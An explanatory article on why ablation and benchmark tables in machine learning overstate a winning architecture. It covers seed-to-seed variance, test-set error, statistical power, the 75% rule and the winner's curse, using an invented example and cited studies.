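# How ablation and benchmark tables in machine learning overstate a single winning architecture

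## What an ablation table measures and what a claim of superiority adds

An ablation table in a machine-learning paper lists the score of a complete system beside the scores of versions with one part removed or replaced. It usually follows a results table, which compares the same system with older ones. Together, the two tables are the standard evidence that a new neural-network architecture improves on its predecessors and that a particular part of it is responsible for the improvement. The practice has a good record in some respects. *Are We Learning Yet?*, a 2021 review of evaluation methods by Liao, Taori and colleagues, credits much of the excitement about machine learning since 2010 to a single competition, ImageNet, in which programs sort photographs into categories and the most accurate program wins. The review also collects many reported advances that shrank or vanished when other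 researchers examined the comparison more closely.

### Training and scoring a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, that turns an input such as a photograph into an output such as the label "cat". Its architecture is the set of operations it performs and how they connect. One well-known architectural feature is the residual connection, an extra path that carries a layer's input around the layer and adds it to the layer's output. Residual connections allow deeper networks, and networks that use them, called ResNets, beat an older design called VGG on ImageNet.

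Training sets the weights. They start at random values. The training program then takes a small batch of examples, computes the loss (a number that grows with the errors in the network's outputs) and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. In the simplest version the update for a weight w is

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where L is the loss on the batch, ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes with that weight, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. A training run repeats this step many thousands of times. Everything about training other than the architecture is the training recipe: the data, the optimizer (the exact rule for the step), the learning rate, the batch size, the length of the run, and any augmentation, meaning altered copies of the examples, such as mirrored photographs.

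A hyperparameter is a setting, such as the learning rate, that is chosen before training rather than learned from the data. Researchers can't calculate the best values in advance, so they train the network with several and keep what works. The tuning budget is the number of settings they try, or the compute they spend trying them. The seed is a number that fixes the random choices of a run, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Two runs that differ only in the seed end with different weights and usually slightly different scores.

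Researchers need to score a network on examples it did not train on, since it can do well on its training data by memorizing it. They hold out a validation set for making choices, such as which learning rate to keep, and a test set for the final score only. A benchmark is a fixed dataset or set of tasks, with a scoring rule, on which people compare models. The baseline is the existing model that a new architecture has to beat. Liao and colleagues separate the concrete problem (these photographs, this accuracy score) from the abstract task (recognizing what is in an image). A benchmark is a concrete problem that researchers treat as a sign of progress on the abstract task. Whether it is a good sign of that progress is a separate question from which model scored highest.

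### An invented example

Suppose a team proposes an image classifier called Braid with two new parts: a gate, which switches off some of the network's internal signals depending on the image, and a second path, which processes a low-resolution copy of the image. The team compares Braid with two baselines on two benchmarks of 10,000 test images each. The scores are percentages of images labelled correctly, and bold marks the best in each column.

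| Architecture | Benchmark A | Benchmark B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 76.1 | 81.9 | 79.0 |
| Older rival | 77.4 | **83.0** | 80.2 |
| Braid | **78.2** | 82.8 | **80.5** |

The ablation table comes next, for Benchmark A only.

| Version of Braid | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Full Braid | **78.2** | |
| Without the gate | 77.1 | −1.1 |
| Without the second path | 77.6 | −0.6 |

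Most readers will see the bold type in the bottom row of the upper table and conclude that Braid is the new state of the art. Strictly, that phrase means the best known result on a benchmark, though people often take it to mean general superiority. Oh (2026), in *Position*, found that the share of papers with such a claim in the abstract frequently exceeds 30% at major AI conferences. The lower table then seems to explain the win. Without the gate, Braid would fall behind the older rival, so readers infer that the gate makes it better.

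One trained copy of Braid labelled 7,820 of the 10,000 images in Benchmark A correctly, 80 more than one trained copy of the older rival. On Benchmark B, the rival labelled 20 more correctly than Braid. A copy of Braid trained without its gate labelled 110 fewer images correctly on Benchmark A than the full version. Neither table gives the spread of scores between seeds, the number of designs the team tried before settling on this one, the tuning budget for each architecture, or whether all three models were trained with the same recipe. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026), a tutorial for beginning researchers, gives a similar example from job scheduling. A bare statement that one method improved on another by 60% could reflect a real advantage, one lucky seed, or an artifact of unrealistic test conditions, and "the reader cannot tell which".

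Who ran the experiment also matters. Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position Paper* that most comparisons of methods appear in the paper that introduces the new method, and usually favour it. The inventors know their own method far better than its competitors, and the datasets they pick may happen to suit it. Herrmann and colleagues attribute the pattern to a general lack of awareness of how little such a comparison can establish beyond its datasets, rather than to deliberate manipulation.

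### Seven claims, in rising strength

Authors use tables like these to support different claims, and often switch between them within a paragraph. For Braid, the claims would be as follows.

1. *This run scored higher.* A particular trained copy of Braid beat a particular trained copy of the older rival on Benchmark A. The table settles this, as long as the code and the scoring are correct.
2. *Braid scores higher on average.* This is a statement about an architecture and its recipe, of which any trained copy is one sample. It needs several runs of each contestant with different seeds, and a gap that is large next to the spread. Extra test images cannot stand in for extra runs: Krishnamachari warns students against treating a million measurements from one run as a million independent observations.
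3. *Braid beats properly tuned rivals.* Repeated runs show only that the gap is stable under the settings used. If the team tried fifty learning rates for Braid and copied the rival's score from an old paper, the gap may be perfectly stable and still come from the tuning. Here the evidence has to include the strongest available baselines, trained on the same data with comparable tuning budgets.
4. *The gate causes the gain.* Braid differs from its rivals in many ways at once, so beating them, however fairly, cannot identify the cause. That takes a control that lacks the gate and matches Braid in everything else that could move the score, including size, compute and tuning.
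5. *The gain holds on other data.* A clean ablation on Benchmark A is evidence about Benchmark A. Extending the result takes further datasets, preferably ones that played no part in the design.
6. *The gain holds at other sizes.* A gap between two small networks can close or reverse when both are a hundred times larger. Only training at several sizes and compute budgets can tell.
7. *Braid is the superior architecture.* Someone has to spell out which tasks, sizes and costs the word "superior" covers, and then test across them. First place in a column of averages leaves nearly all of that open; in the example Braid comes first on average while losing one benchmark of the two.

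Papers tend to build their case in this order, but the claims do not form a strict chain of logical implication. The gate could well add 1.1 points to Braid even if a carefully tuned rival beats Braid both with and without it. The causal claim would then be true and the claim about rivals false. At every step, evidence for one claim is not enough to establish a stronger one.

The ablation table in particular is meant to support the causal claim. Fostiropoulos and Itti explain in *ABLATOR* that an ablation is meant to show how each part contributes to performance, whereas a hyperparameter search looks for the single best configuration. Mixing the two can mislead. In their 2023 experiments, they compared five optimizers on one dataset twice, with the same budget each time. Under random sampling, every optimizer received about a fifth of the trials. A search algorithm that concentrates on promising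 settings gave 76% of the trials to one optimizer, and the optimizers that received few trials scored lower than they had under random sampling. A team that fills its ablation table with results from a tuning search risks the same distortion.

### How widespread the problem is

Liao and colleagues' 2021 review drew on 107 papers that had re-examined evaluations in computer vision, language processing, recommender systems, reinforcement learning, graph learning and other fields. They sorted the failures into two groups. Failures of internal validity make the comparison on the benchmark itself unreliable. Some come from differences in implementation. BLEU, the usual automatic score for translations, can differ by up to 1.8 points depending on the parameters used to compute it, while the gap between first and second place on one translation benchmark at the time was 0.14 points. Others come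 from flawed test sets. In CIFAR-100, an image benchmark, a tenth of the test images had duplicates in the training data. This group also includes weak baselines. In several fields, the reviewers repeatedly found new methods that had a larger tuning budget, or a better underlying network, than the methods they beat.

External validity fails when a sound benchmark result does not carry over to the task the benchmark is meant to represent. For instance, classifiers that seemed able to detect a collapsed lung in X-rays had learned to spot the chest drain that doctors insert to treat one. Liao and colleagues also drew a random sample of papers from four major conferences between 2016 and 2021 and kept the 103 that used benchmarks. Those papers tested on 4.1 datasets on average, and more than 65% used three or fewer.

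Studies of ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and more than a hundred Kaggle competitions found that reusing test sets inflated scores little or not at all, even though researchers have reused popular test sets for a decade or more. The review's 107 sources come from researchers who were looking for problems, so the review can show how many fields have these problems but not what share of ordinary papers do.

A newer review has the same limit. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, reviewed 257 papers on evaluation published between 1981 and 2024, mostly about language processing, and identified 22 recurring concerns. Two of these, both about the proper use of statistical tests, appeared in none of the reviewed papers from 2022 to 2024. The reviewers also examined the author checklist from NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. It touches on 6 of the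 22 concerns, and none of its items covers the experimental design of comparisons between models.

Actual rates come from studies that survey many papers. The newest covers graph learning, where networks take inputs such as molecules or webs of citations. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, used language models to extract 27,723 results from 885 peer-reviewed papers. In 67.1% of the papers, at least one method had a score significantly worse than one already reported for it elsewhere. The same was true of 16.8% of individual results, which is probably the better guide, since a paper with dozens of results counts toward the first figure if even one is worse. Both figures are rough. Ritzert matched methods by name and counted any difference as significant where neither paper gave a standard deviation, which could inflate the figures. But the extraction missed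 about a third of the results in a manual check, so some better earlier scores must have been missed. Neither of the field's two main families of architecture dominates the best published scores. Message-passing networks, in which each node of the graph gathers information from its neighbours, lead on 47.2% of datasets, and graph transformers, which use the attention mechanism also found in language models, lead on 39.1%.

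Nobody seems to have counted faulty ablations on that scale. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) contains a small audit, drawn from nine studies, of ablations that alter or remove semantic information, meaning information about what the data stand for. Eighteen of the comparisons came with an explicit claim that this information improved prediction. In one, the control removed the component and kept everything else the same. Eleven clearly failed that standard, and the other six were not described in enough detail to judge. The paper's authors decline to treat the audit as an estimate for the literature.

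How often papers report uncertainty varies a good deal by field. Ritzert found that the share of graph learning papers giving standard deviations rose from 36.4% in 2017 to about 80% in 2022 and has stayed there. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring what Matters* that only 16.0% of 445 papers introducing language model benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

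Medical imaging comes closest to the Braid example. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 papers from one 2023 conference. More than 80% claimed to outperform earlier methods and put the best score in bold. Of the classification papers, 13% ran a significance test, as did 10% of the papers on segmentation (outlining structures in an image). The typical classification paper had a winning margin of one percentage point on a test set of 500 images, or five images. From the published scores, the researchers estimated the probability that the winner was not really better than the runner-up. It was above 5% in 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers, and above 30% in 58% and 25% respectively. These probabilities don't make the claims false. They also depend on an assumption about how often two models succeed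 on the same images, which papers rarely report, although the conclusion held when the researchers varied it. They calculate that a classification paper would need at least eight times the usual 500 images to support a one-point gain in accuracy. That figure accounts only for chance in which images land in the test set, not for chance in the training runs.

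## Missing seeds: how chance differences between runs look like a better architecture

In the invented example, Braid's lead of 80 images over the older rival on Benchmark A may come from its architecture, or from luck in the training seeds or in which 10,000 images make up the test set. The two kinds of luck need separate treatment, because training more copies doesn't fix an unrepresentative test set and adding test images doesn't make up for a lucky run.

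### Error from a finite test set

Suppose a trained network would label a fraction p of all photographs of some kind correctly, and researchers test it on n of them picked at random. The measured accuracy will miss p by a typical distance called the standard error:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a network is right 95% of the time, its measured accuracy on 10,000 test images has a standard error of √(0.95 × 0.05 / 10,000) = 0.0022, or about 0.22 percentage points. If a model is right half the time, its measured accuracy on 500 questions has a standard error of about 2.2 points. A measured score lands within two standard errors of the true one about 95% of the time, so a score of 95.0% on the first test is compatible with a true accuracy from about 94.6% to 95.4%, and a score of 50% on the second with one from about 45.5% to 54.5%.

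Some popular tests are much smaller. AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, has 30 questions, so one more correct answer raises a model's score by about 3 points, as *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) points out. Reasoning models also choose their words partly at random, so scores vary even when the weights stay fixed. Across 20 evaluation runs per model, AIME scores varied by up to 15 points.

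Rerunning a finished model doesn't measure the uncertainty that comes from the choice of test questions, because every rerun uses the same ones. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that interpret images and video, reports three runs of one model, set always to give its most likely answer. The scores had a standard deviation below 0.5 points on all five tasks measured. The paper warns against using that figure to judge whether two models differ, since the choice of test items is a larger source of uncertainty.

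### Variation between training runs

Reimers and Gurevych showed in 2017 that the choice of seed could change the reported results of neural sequence taggers, which label each word in a sentence. *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software* (2026) lists their paper among the early work on the problem. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), researchers trained a simulated running robot ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. A t-test on the two groups gave p = 0.0016, which most readers would take as strong evidence that the groups used different algorithms.

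Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured how much each source of randomness contributes to the variation between runs. They used five tasks: classifying small photographs (the CIFAR-10 benchmark), outlining objects in images, two language tasks with the model BERT, and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule. For each source of randomness, they trained 200 times with a fresh random choice for that source and held the others fixed. To vary the data, they drew new training and test sets by bootstrapping (sampling with replacement). They also repeated automatic hyperparameter searches 20 times with each of three search methods to measure how much chance in the search changes the final score.

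Scores varied most when the data changed. Changing the starting weights generally produced less than half as much variance, about the same as changing the order of the examples. Repeating the hyperparameter search had a similar effect on average. On the three classification tasks, the standard error formula gave values close to the spread observed with new data, so most of that spread probably comes from the limited size of the test sets. The total variation was about as large as the individual improvements that papers had reported on the same benchmarks.

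Bouthillier and colleagues also got different results with different models of graphics processor and different versions of PyTorch, the library they trained with. They could not make the image-outlining task repeat exactly, even with every seed fixed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, advises anyone who can't reproduce a single-seed score to suspect a changed library or script before the seed.

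Which source of variation matters more differs between studies. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model), scored models on 1,000 questions, which implies a test-set error of about ±3.4 points. Variation between training runs was roughly twice as large. The researchers had been comparing recipes while assuming, without saying so, that the same recipe would get the same score each time.

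Runs also vary by chance in pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict ordinary text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), researchers trained a model with 300 million weights five times for each source of randomness. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied, so either source alone produced most of the spread. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar figure for a model with 124 million weights. The training losses of two runs that differed only in seed were, on average, a little more than 0.01 apart.

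Differences that small in the loss can go with large differences in benchmark accuracy. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, compared architectures at a size common in academic work, 1.3 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). Changing the random starting weights or the data order could shift accuracy by 2 to 4%. Allen-Zhu writes that a 2% benchmark gain at this scale is often just this random variation.

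### A true gap of 0.2 points

Noise between runs can put the worse architecture on top. Suppose architecture A scores 0.2 points higher than architecture B on average over all possible training runs, and each architecture's scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. If each is trained once, A's score minus B's has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of √(0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.42. If the noise is normally distributed, B scores higher about 32% of the time and appears in bold in the table.

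Averaging n runs of each architecture reduces the standard deviation of the difference to 0.3 × √(2/n). The last column below gives the power, which is the chance that a test at the usual 5% level detects the gap.

| Runs of each architecture | Standard deviation of the difference | Chance that B comes out ahead | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 32% | 8% |
| 3 | 0.24 | 21% | 13% |
| 5 | 0.19 | 15% | 18% |
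| 10 | 0.13 | 7% | 32% |
| 36 | 0.07 | 0.2% | 81% |

Three seeds, a common choice, still leave the worse architecture ahead one time in five. Researchers usually aim for a power of 80%, and the number of runs of each architecture that this takes is

n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the true gap. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and the 80% power. Here n = 2 × 0.09 × 7.85 / 0.04 = 35.3, so 36 runs each, or 72 in all. The formula treats σ as known. Researchers who estimate it from the same runs need slightly more.

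The number of runs needed falls with the square of the gap. A true gap of 0.4 points needs 9 runs of each architecture, and a gap of one full point needs 2, so only claims about small gaps need dozens of seeds. Low power is also a problem for sceptics. If a three-seed comparison finds no significant difference, that is almost no evidence that the architectures are equal, because a test with 13% power would usually miss the gap.

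### Sharing the luck between contestants

Researchers need fewer runs if the two architectures share as many sources of randomness as possible. For example, run 1 of A and run 1 of B can use the same data split and data order. Some of the noise then shifts both scores in the same direction and cancels when they are subtracted. The variance of the difference becomes 2σ²(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between paired scores. With ρ = 0.5, the 36 runs in the example drop to 18, while with ρ = 0, pairing doesn't reduce the number of runs.

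For comparisons of architectures, ρ may well be small. The same seed produces unrelated starting weights in networks of different shapes, so Bouthillier and colleagues note that pairing on starting weights helps little, though it does no harm. Sharing the data order seems to help little in pretraining either. In the 300-million-weight experiment, runs with the same data order varied about 93% as much as runs with nothing in common, which implies a ρ of only about 0.14. This estimate is rough, because a standard deviation estimated from five runs is typically off by a third.

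Test items are much easier to pair, because both models answer the same ones. Take the 0.8-point gap between Braid (78.2%) and the older rival (77.4%). If the two scores came from separate sets of 10,000 images, the standard error of the gap would be 0.59 points, and two equally good models would show a gap at least that large about 17% of the time. Now suppose the two networks disagreed on 1,000 images, with Braid alone right on 540 of them and the rival alone right on 460. McNemar's test uses only those 1,000 images. If the models were equally good, each of these images would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as uneven as 540 to 460 would occur about 1% of the time.

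The same two accuracies can be weak or fairly strong evidence, depending on how much the two models' errors overlap. Papers rarely report this overlap, as Christodoulou and colleagues found in medical imaging. The coin-toss calculation also covers only these two trained copies, and training a second copy of each architecture could still reverse the order.

### The 75% rule

Bouthillier and colleagues propose a rule for deciding whether architecture A is better than B that accounts for the noise between runs. The rule is to train both architectures many times in pairs and use the share of pairs that A wins to estimate P(A > B), which is 50% if the two are tied. They set 75% as the threshold for a meaningful improvement, a level that separated noise from published improvements in their five tasks. A can still pass with 70% of the wins, because the test only requires a 95% confidence interval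 around the share with its lower end above 50% and its upper end above 75%. Detecting a true P(A > B) of 75% with a 5% risk of missing it takes 29 runs of each architecture.

They then compared this rule with common practice in simulations based on the noise they had measured. Running each method once and declaring a winner if the difference exceeded a set margin gave false positives about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of real improvements. Averaging 50 runs and applying the same margin cut false positives below 5% but missed about 90% of real improvements. Their rule, also with 50 runs, gave about 5% false positives and missed about 30%. Averaging missed so many largely because of the margin, which they set to the average published improvement, about twice the standard deviation between runs.

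If typical published gains were real at their full size, comparing a single run of each architecture would rank them correctly about 92% of the time. But published gains tend to be inflated because they come from winning scores, so the actual rate is probably lower.

The worked comparison fails the 75% rule because A beats B in only 68% of single-run pairs. More runs would make that estimate more precise but would not raise it to 75%. A team might still want A for its 0.2-point gain. The rule compares a gain with the noise but ignores how useful the gain is, which is a weakness when many small, real gains add up.

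### Splitting the variance into its parts

A team deciding whether to use its compute for more training runs, more test items or more evaluations of each trained model needs to know which contributes the most noise. Variance component analysis, a method from educational testing, estimates each contribution separately. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, applied it to a comparison of two small networks that steer an agent through a grid world to find a red ball. One was an LSTM, which carries a memory from step to step, and the other was an MLP, which has no memory. The agent sees only the squares in front of it, so memory should help.

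Reveron-Fonseca trained both networks with the same 30 seeds, tested every copy on the same 64 maps, and repeated each test three times with new random choices of action. The analysis treats the result of seed s on map m in repetition r as a sum:

result = overall mean + effect of s + effect of m + effect of s and m together + leftover noise

The spread of each term across the data gives its variance. For a comparison in which both networks share seeds and maps, the quantity that determines the number of seeds is

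V = σ²(seed) + σ²(seed × map) / M + σ²(noise) / (M × R)

where M is the number of maps and R the number of repetitions, and all three variances refer to the difference between the networks. The number of seeds needed to detect a gap δ is 7.85 × V / δ², the same formula as before with V in place of 2σ². In Reveron-Fonseca's data, a gap of 20 points needs 3 seeds, a gap of 10 points needs 11, and a gap of 5 points needs 43. Testing every copy three times instead of once lowers the last number only to 36, because most of V is genuine variation between training runs, which no amount of retesting removes.

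The advice reverses for a different summary of the same experiment. Papers on such agents often report a yes-or-no judgment, based on the learning curve, of whether a network "acquired" the task. Evaluation noise accounted for about 76% of the variation in that judgment. When Reveron-Fonseca replayed the saved networks with new random choices, the judgment changed for 8 of the 30 LSTM runs. Detecting a 10-point difference in the share of runs that acquire the task would take 93 seeds with one evaluation each, or 46 with three.

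Maps were the largest source of variance in a single network's score, but their average difficulty cancels in a comparison because both networks face the same ones. Some maps suit one network better than the other, though, and that effect doesn't cancel. It doesn't matter for a claim about the 64 maps themselves, but for a claim about new maps it raises the number of seeds needed to estimate the gap to within 5 points from 21 to 178. Reveron-Fonseca advises adding maps rather than seeds.

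The LSTM won by 25.1 points. It was ahead on 29 of the 30 seeds and tied on the other. A three-seed pilot had shown it ahead by 17 to 42 points, so three seeds were enough to establish the direction of a gap this large, but they left its size very uncertain. The method should carry over to other comparisons, but the seed counts won't, because the experiment covers only one task and two tiny networks.

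### Seed 42 and the Three-Phase Transformer

*Three-Phase Transformer* (Abu Ayyash, 2026), a language-model study published in April 2026, reports a single-seed result that did not hold up in the author's own further tests. Abu Ayyash modified the transformer, the standard architecture of language models, by dividing its internal vectors into three equal channels and rotating them 120° apart, as in three-phase electric power. A natural ablation replaces the three channels with one. Abu Ayyash first did this at 123 million weights with seed 42. The three-channel version reached a perplexity (a measure derived from the loss, where lower is better) of 16.06, against 16.17 for the single channel, and it was ahead at all 30 checks during training.

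Abu Ayyash then trained both versions with two more seeds.

| Seed | Three channels | One channel | Better version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.24 | 16.11 | One channel |
| 42 | 16.06 | 16.17 | Three channels |
| 100 | 16.21 | 16.01 | One channel |

Seed 42 gave the three-channel version its best of three results and the single channel its worst. Abu Ayyash concludes that a comparison at this seed "maximally inflates the apparent gap". That is true only for gaps that favour three channels, since the gap at seed 100 is twice as wide and favours the single channel. On average the single channel was ahead by 0.08, with a standard error of 0.09, so the experiment doesn't show which is better. The lead at all 30 checkpoints doesn't amount to 30 independent confirmations, because all the checkpoints came from the same pair of runs and shared the same chance effects.

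Three seeds don't show that the versions are equal, either. A 95% confidence interval based on the three differences runs from about 0.3 in favour of three channels to about 0.5 in favour of one channel. If the true gap is 0.08, detecting it would take about 34 pairs of runs. Pairing by seed did not help here. The paired differences varied more than we would expect from unrelated runs, given the spread of each version, though three pairs are too few to conclude much from that.

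The paper's main claim is based on a different comparison, in which the new architecture scored 16.06 and an ordinary transformer 17.31. The ordinary transformer had only one run, with seed 42. Abu Ayyash assumes that the transformer's scores vary about as much as the new architecture's and estimates the improvement at roughly nine times the noise. Even if that assumption is off by a factor of two, luck with seeds is unlikely to explain the gap. Measuring the spread would still have been better, since the extra runs take about two hours each.

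Seed 42 is a popular default, and some practitioners believe it works better than other seeds. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) tested this by fine-tuning language models on standard tasks with five seeds, and found that none was consistently better. Results varied a good deal with the seed on some tasks and barely at all on others.

### How many papers repeat their runs

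*We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) examined 85 papers from the main archive of language-processing research and found that more than half used seeds in a risky way. They either ran everything with a single fixed seed, or varied only the seed and treated the resulting spread as the full uncertainty of a comparison. Measurements by Bouthillier and colleagues support the concern about the second practice. In their five tasks, averaging any number of runs that differed only in starting weights was never more reliable than averaging two runs in which everything varied, including the data and the hyperparameter search.

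Reinforcement learning was known early on for using too few runs. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) reports that every deep reinforcement-learning paper in one well-known review had used five seeds or fewer, and that some had averaged only their best runs. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021), which scanned large numbers of seeds in image classification, gives its author's impression, not a count, that published results almost never combine several runs. *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025) remarks, also without a count, that many recent papers average over several seeds but leave out the variance.

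There seems to be no recent field-wide count of how many seeds papers use. The nearest figures are Ritzert's on standard deviations in graph learning and those of Bean and colleagues on uncertainty estimates in language-model benchmark papers, but neither is a count of training runs. A standard deviation may describe repeated training, different data splits or repeated evaluation of one trained model, and readers can't use it unless they know which. The checklist that accompanies *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), a paper on training AI agents to do machine-learning research, asks authors to state the source of the variation.

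### When a run is too expensive to repeat

In the same checklist, *ML-AutoResearch* answers "No" to the question about error bars and gives the usual reason, that repeating full training runs was "not feasible under our compute budget". It describes this as common for large training setups and adds that evaluation gave consistent results across reruns. As the VANTAGE-Bench check showed, rerunning the evaluation of one trained model doesn't measure the variation between training runs.

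The reply is reasonable, because no one will do a training run 36 times if it takes thousands of processors for weeks. Researchers have several partial substitutes for repeating the run.

One option is to repeat only the comparison on which the conclusion depends. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether language models benefit from a first round of training on artificial data. Most of its results come from single runs, since the experiments at 3 billion weights alone used about 1.07 trillion tokens. For the configuration that mattered most, the researchers trained three seeds with and without the extra round. Gains on ordinary language tasks appeared in all three. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, while the baseline varied by 1.6. Three seeds were too few for precise estimates but enough to show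 which effects held up.

Another substitute is to measure the noise on smaller models. *PolyPythias* (2025) is a public collection of language models trained with ten seeds at each of five sizes, so others can study this variation without training the models themselves. But noise may change with size. Abu Ayyash's five runs of a 5.5-million-weight model had a standard deviation of 0.33% of the average perplexity, while the three runs at 123 million weights had 0.59%. The two experiments also used different texts, and neither standard deviation is precise. Still, using the smaller figure for the larger model would have understated the noise by almost half. The gap between architectures can change with size as well, so repeating small runs many times gives a precise answer only for small models.

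A third approach uses the checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during training, of a single run. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained twenty models with 1 billion weights, ten that differed in starting weights and ten in data order. The variation between these runs was closely related to the variation between the last few checkpoints of one run (R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation). Checkpoints can therefore help identify benchmarks that are too noisy to trust, without any extra training runs. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of a 1-billion-weight model varied by 1.7 points across its last 30 checkpoints. However, the two kinds of variation may differ in size even though they are strongly correlated. All the checkpoints of a run also descend from the same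 starting weights, so a lucky start can raise all their scores, and comparing them won't reveal it.

Repeating the hyperparameter search takes much of the computing time in a proper comparison. Bouthillier and colleagues tuned once, then varied everything else, including the data split, across 100 runs. Each estimate took 21 hours of computing, compared with 1,070 hours when they repeated the search for every run. On some tasks, the estimate from a single search was as reliable as one from two full repetitions, and on others it was as reliable as one from a hundred. Allen-Zhu instead compared architectures on artificial tasks that each test one skill, where small models show clear differences. Several of the same differences became clearly visible in Allen-Zhu's preliminary runs with 1 to 8 billion weights and 1 to 2 trillion tokens of ordinary text.

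None of these substitutes can show that a small gap between two large models, each trained once, is more than chance. With one run per architecture, a team can defend a gap several times larger than any plausible noise, as Abu Ayyash does for the main result. For smaller gaps, Bouthillier and colleagues suggest bolding every method in the table that falls within the noise of the best score, so that readers can see a tie.

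## Choosing the winner after seeing the scores

Noise between runs distorts a table more when a team has many runs to choose from. Before Braid reached its final form, the team would have tried other versions, perhaps with a narrower second path or with the gate in a different place, and put the highest-scoring one in the table. The best of many noisy scores tends to overstate the quality of the version that earned it, because the highest score is, on average, partly the result of good luck. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and it can happen without dishonesty.

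### The best of k equal variants

Suppose the Braid team builds ten equally good variants, with identical average scores over all possible training runs. Each variant's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, as in the earlier example. The team trains each variant once and reports the highest score.

The highest of k scores lies below some value x only if all k of them do. If one score falls below x with probability F(x), the highest does so with probability F(x)^k. For normally distributed noise, this leads to a simple result:

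expected best score = μ + σ × c(k)

where μ is the mean that the variants share, σ is the standard deviation between runs, and c(k) depends only on the number of variants. Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018), in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance*, derive the formula and give c(5) = 1.163 and c(10) = 1.539.

| Variants tried (k) | c(k) | False gain if σ = 0.3 | Chance of beating an equally good rival trained once |
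|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 67% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.35 | 83% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 91% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 99% |

The last column follows from symmetry. If ten variants and one rival are all equally good, the rival has a one in eleven chance of scoring highest. Trying ten variants produces a false gain of 0.46 points on average, more than twice the true gap of 0.2 points that took 36 runs of each architecture to detect. Most of the false gain comes from the first few variants, since going from 10 to 100 adds only 0.29 points.

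Real variants differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. Let τ be the standard deviation of the variants' true qualities and σ the standard deviation of the noise in their scores. On average, a fraction τ² / (τ² + σ²) of the winner's lead over the typical variant is real. If τ and σ are both 0.3, the best of ten variants will appear to lead the average one by about 0.65 points, and only half of that lead will be real. The search was worth doing, but the table shows twice the true benefit. To correct this, the team can retrain the winner with new seeds and report only the new runs, which takes little compute compared with the search.

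The same error can make an ablation table look convincing when the parts do nothing. Suppose neither the gate nor the second path has any effect, and Braid's 78.2 is the best of ten runs. The team then trains one run without the gate and one without the second path. Each will score about 0.46 points lower on average, so the table will tend to show that both parts help. The two rows aren't independent evidence, because both are compared with the same lucky score.

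### Trials that never reach the table

Readers could allow for the winner's curse if papers reported k, the number of models trained. Bajgar and colleagues found that most of the more than ten papers they examined with results on the Children's Book Test, a reading benchmark, gave only the score of the best single model and not the number trained. None used a significance test or a confidence interval. They also searched the text of all 194 papers accepted to ICLR 2017, a leading deep-learning conference. Eleven contained a term related to hypothesis testing, and another eleven contained "confidence interval".

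Even a careful team may find k hard to count. It includes abandoned designs and runs stopped early, because each gave the team a chance to keep what looked good. It may also include other people's trials. If twenty groups each test one idea against the same baseline and only the group with the highest score publishes, k is effectively twenty, even though the paper accurately reports one experiment.

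*Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech and colleagues, 2024) lists more than forty ways of improving a reported result that fall short of fraud. One is the golden seed, where researchers run many seeds and report only the best. If scores vary across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the best of a hundred seeds is expected to score about 0.75 points above the average. Other people can reuse a good learning rate and expect to benefit, but there is no reason to expect a lucky seed to help with a different network or dataset. The list also includes further tuning after researchers have seen the test score.

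Choosing on a validation set limits the damage. The test images then play no part in the choice, so the test score is a fair estimate for the particular trained copy the team picked. As an estimate for the architecture it can still be too high, because the next person to train it will get an ordinary copy. For normally distributed scores, Bajgar and colleagues show that

expected test score of the chosen run = μ + ρ × σ × c(k)

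where μ and σ now describe the test scores and ρ is the correlation between validation and test scores across runs. Choosing on the test set itself amounts to setting ρ to 1, which gives the full inflation in the table above. It also makes the score too high for the chosen copy, since some of its success comes from the accident of which images were in the test.

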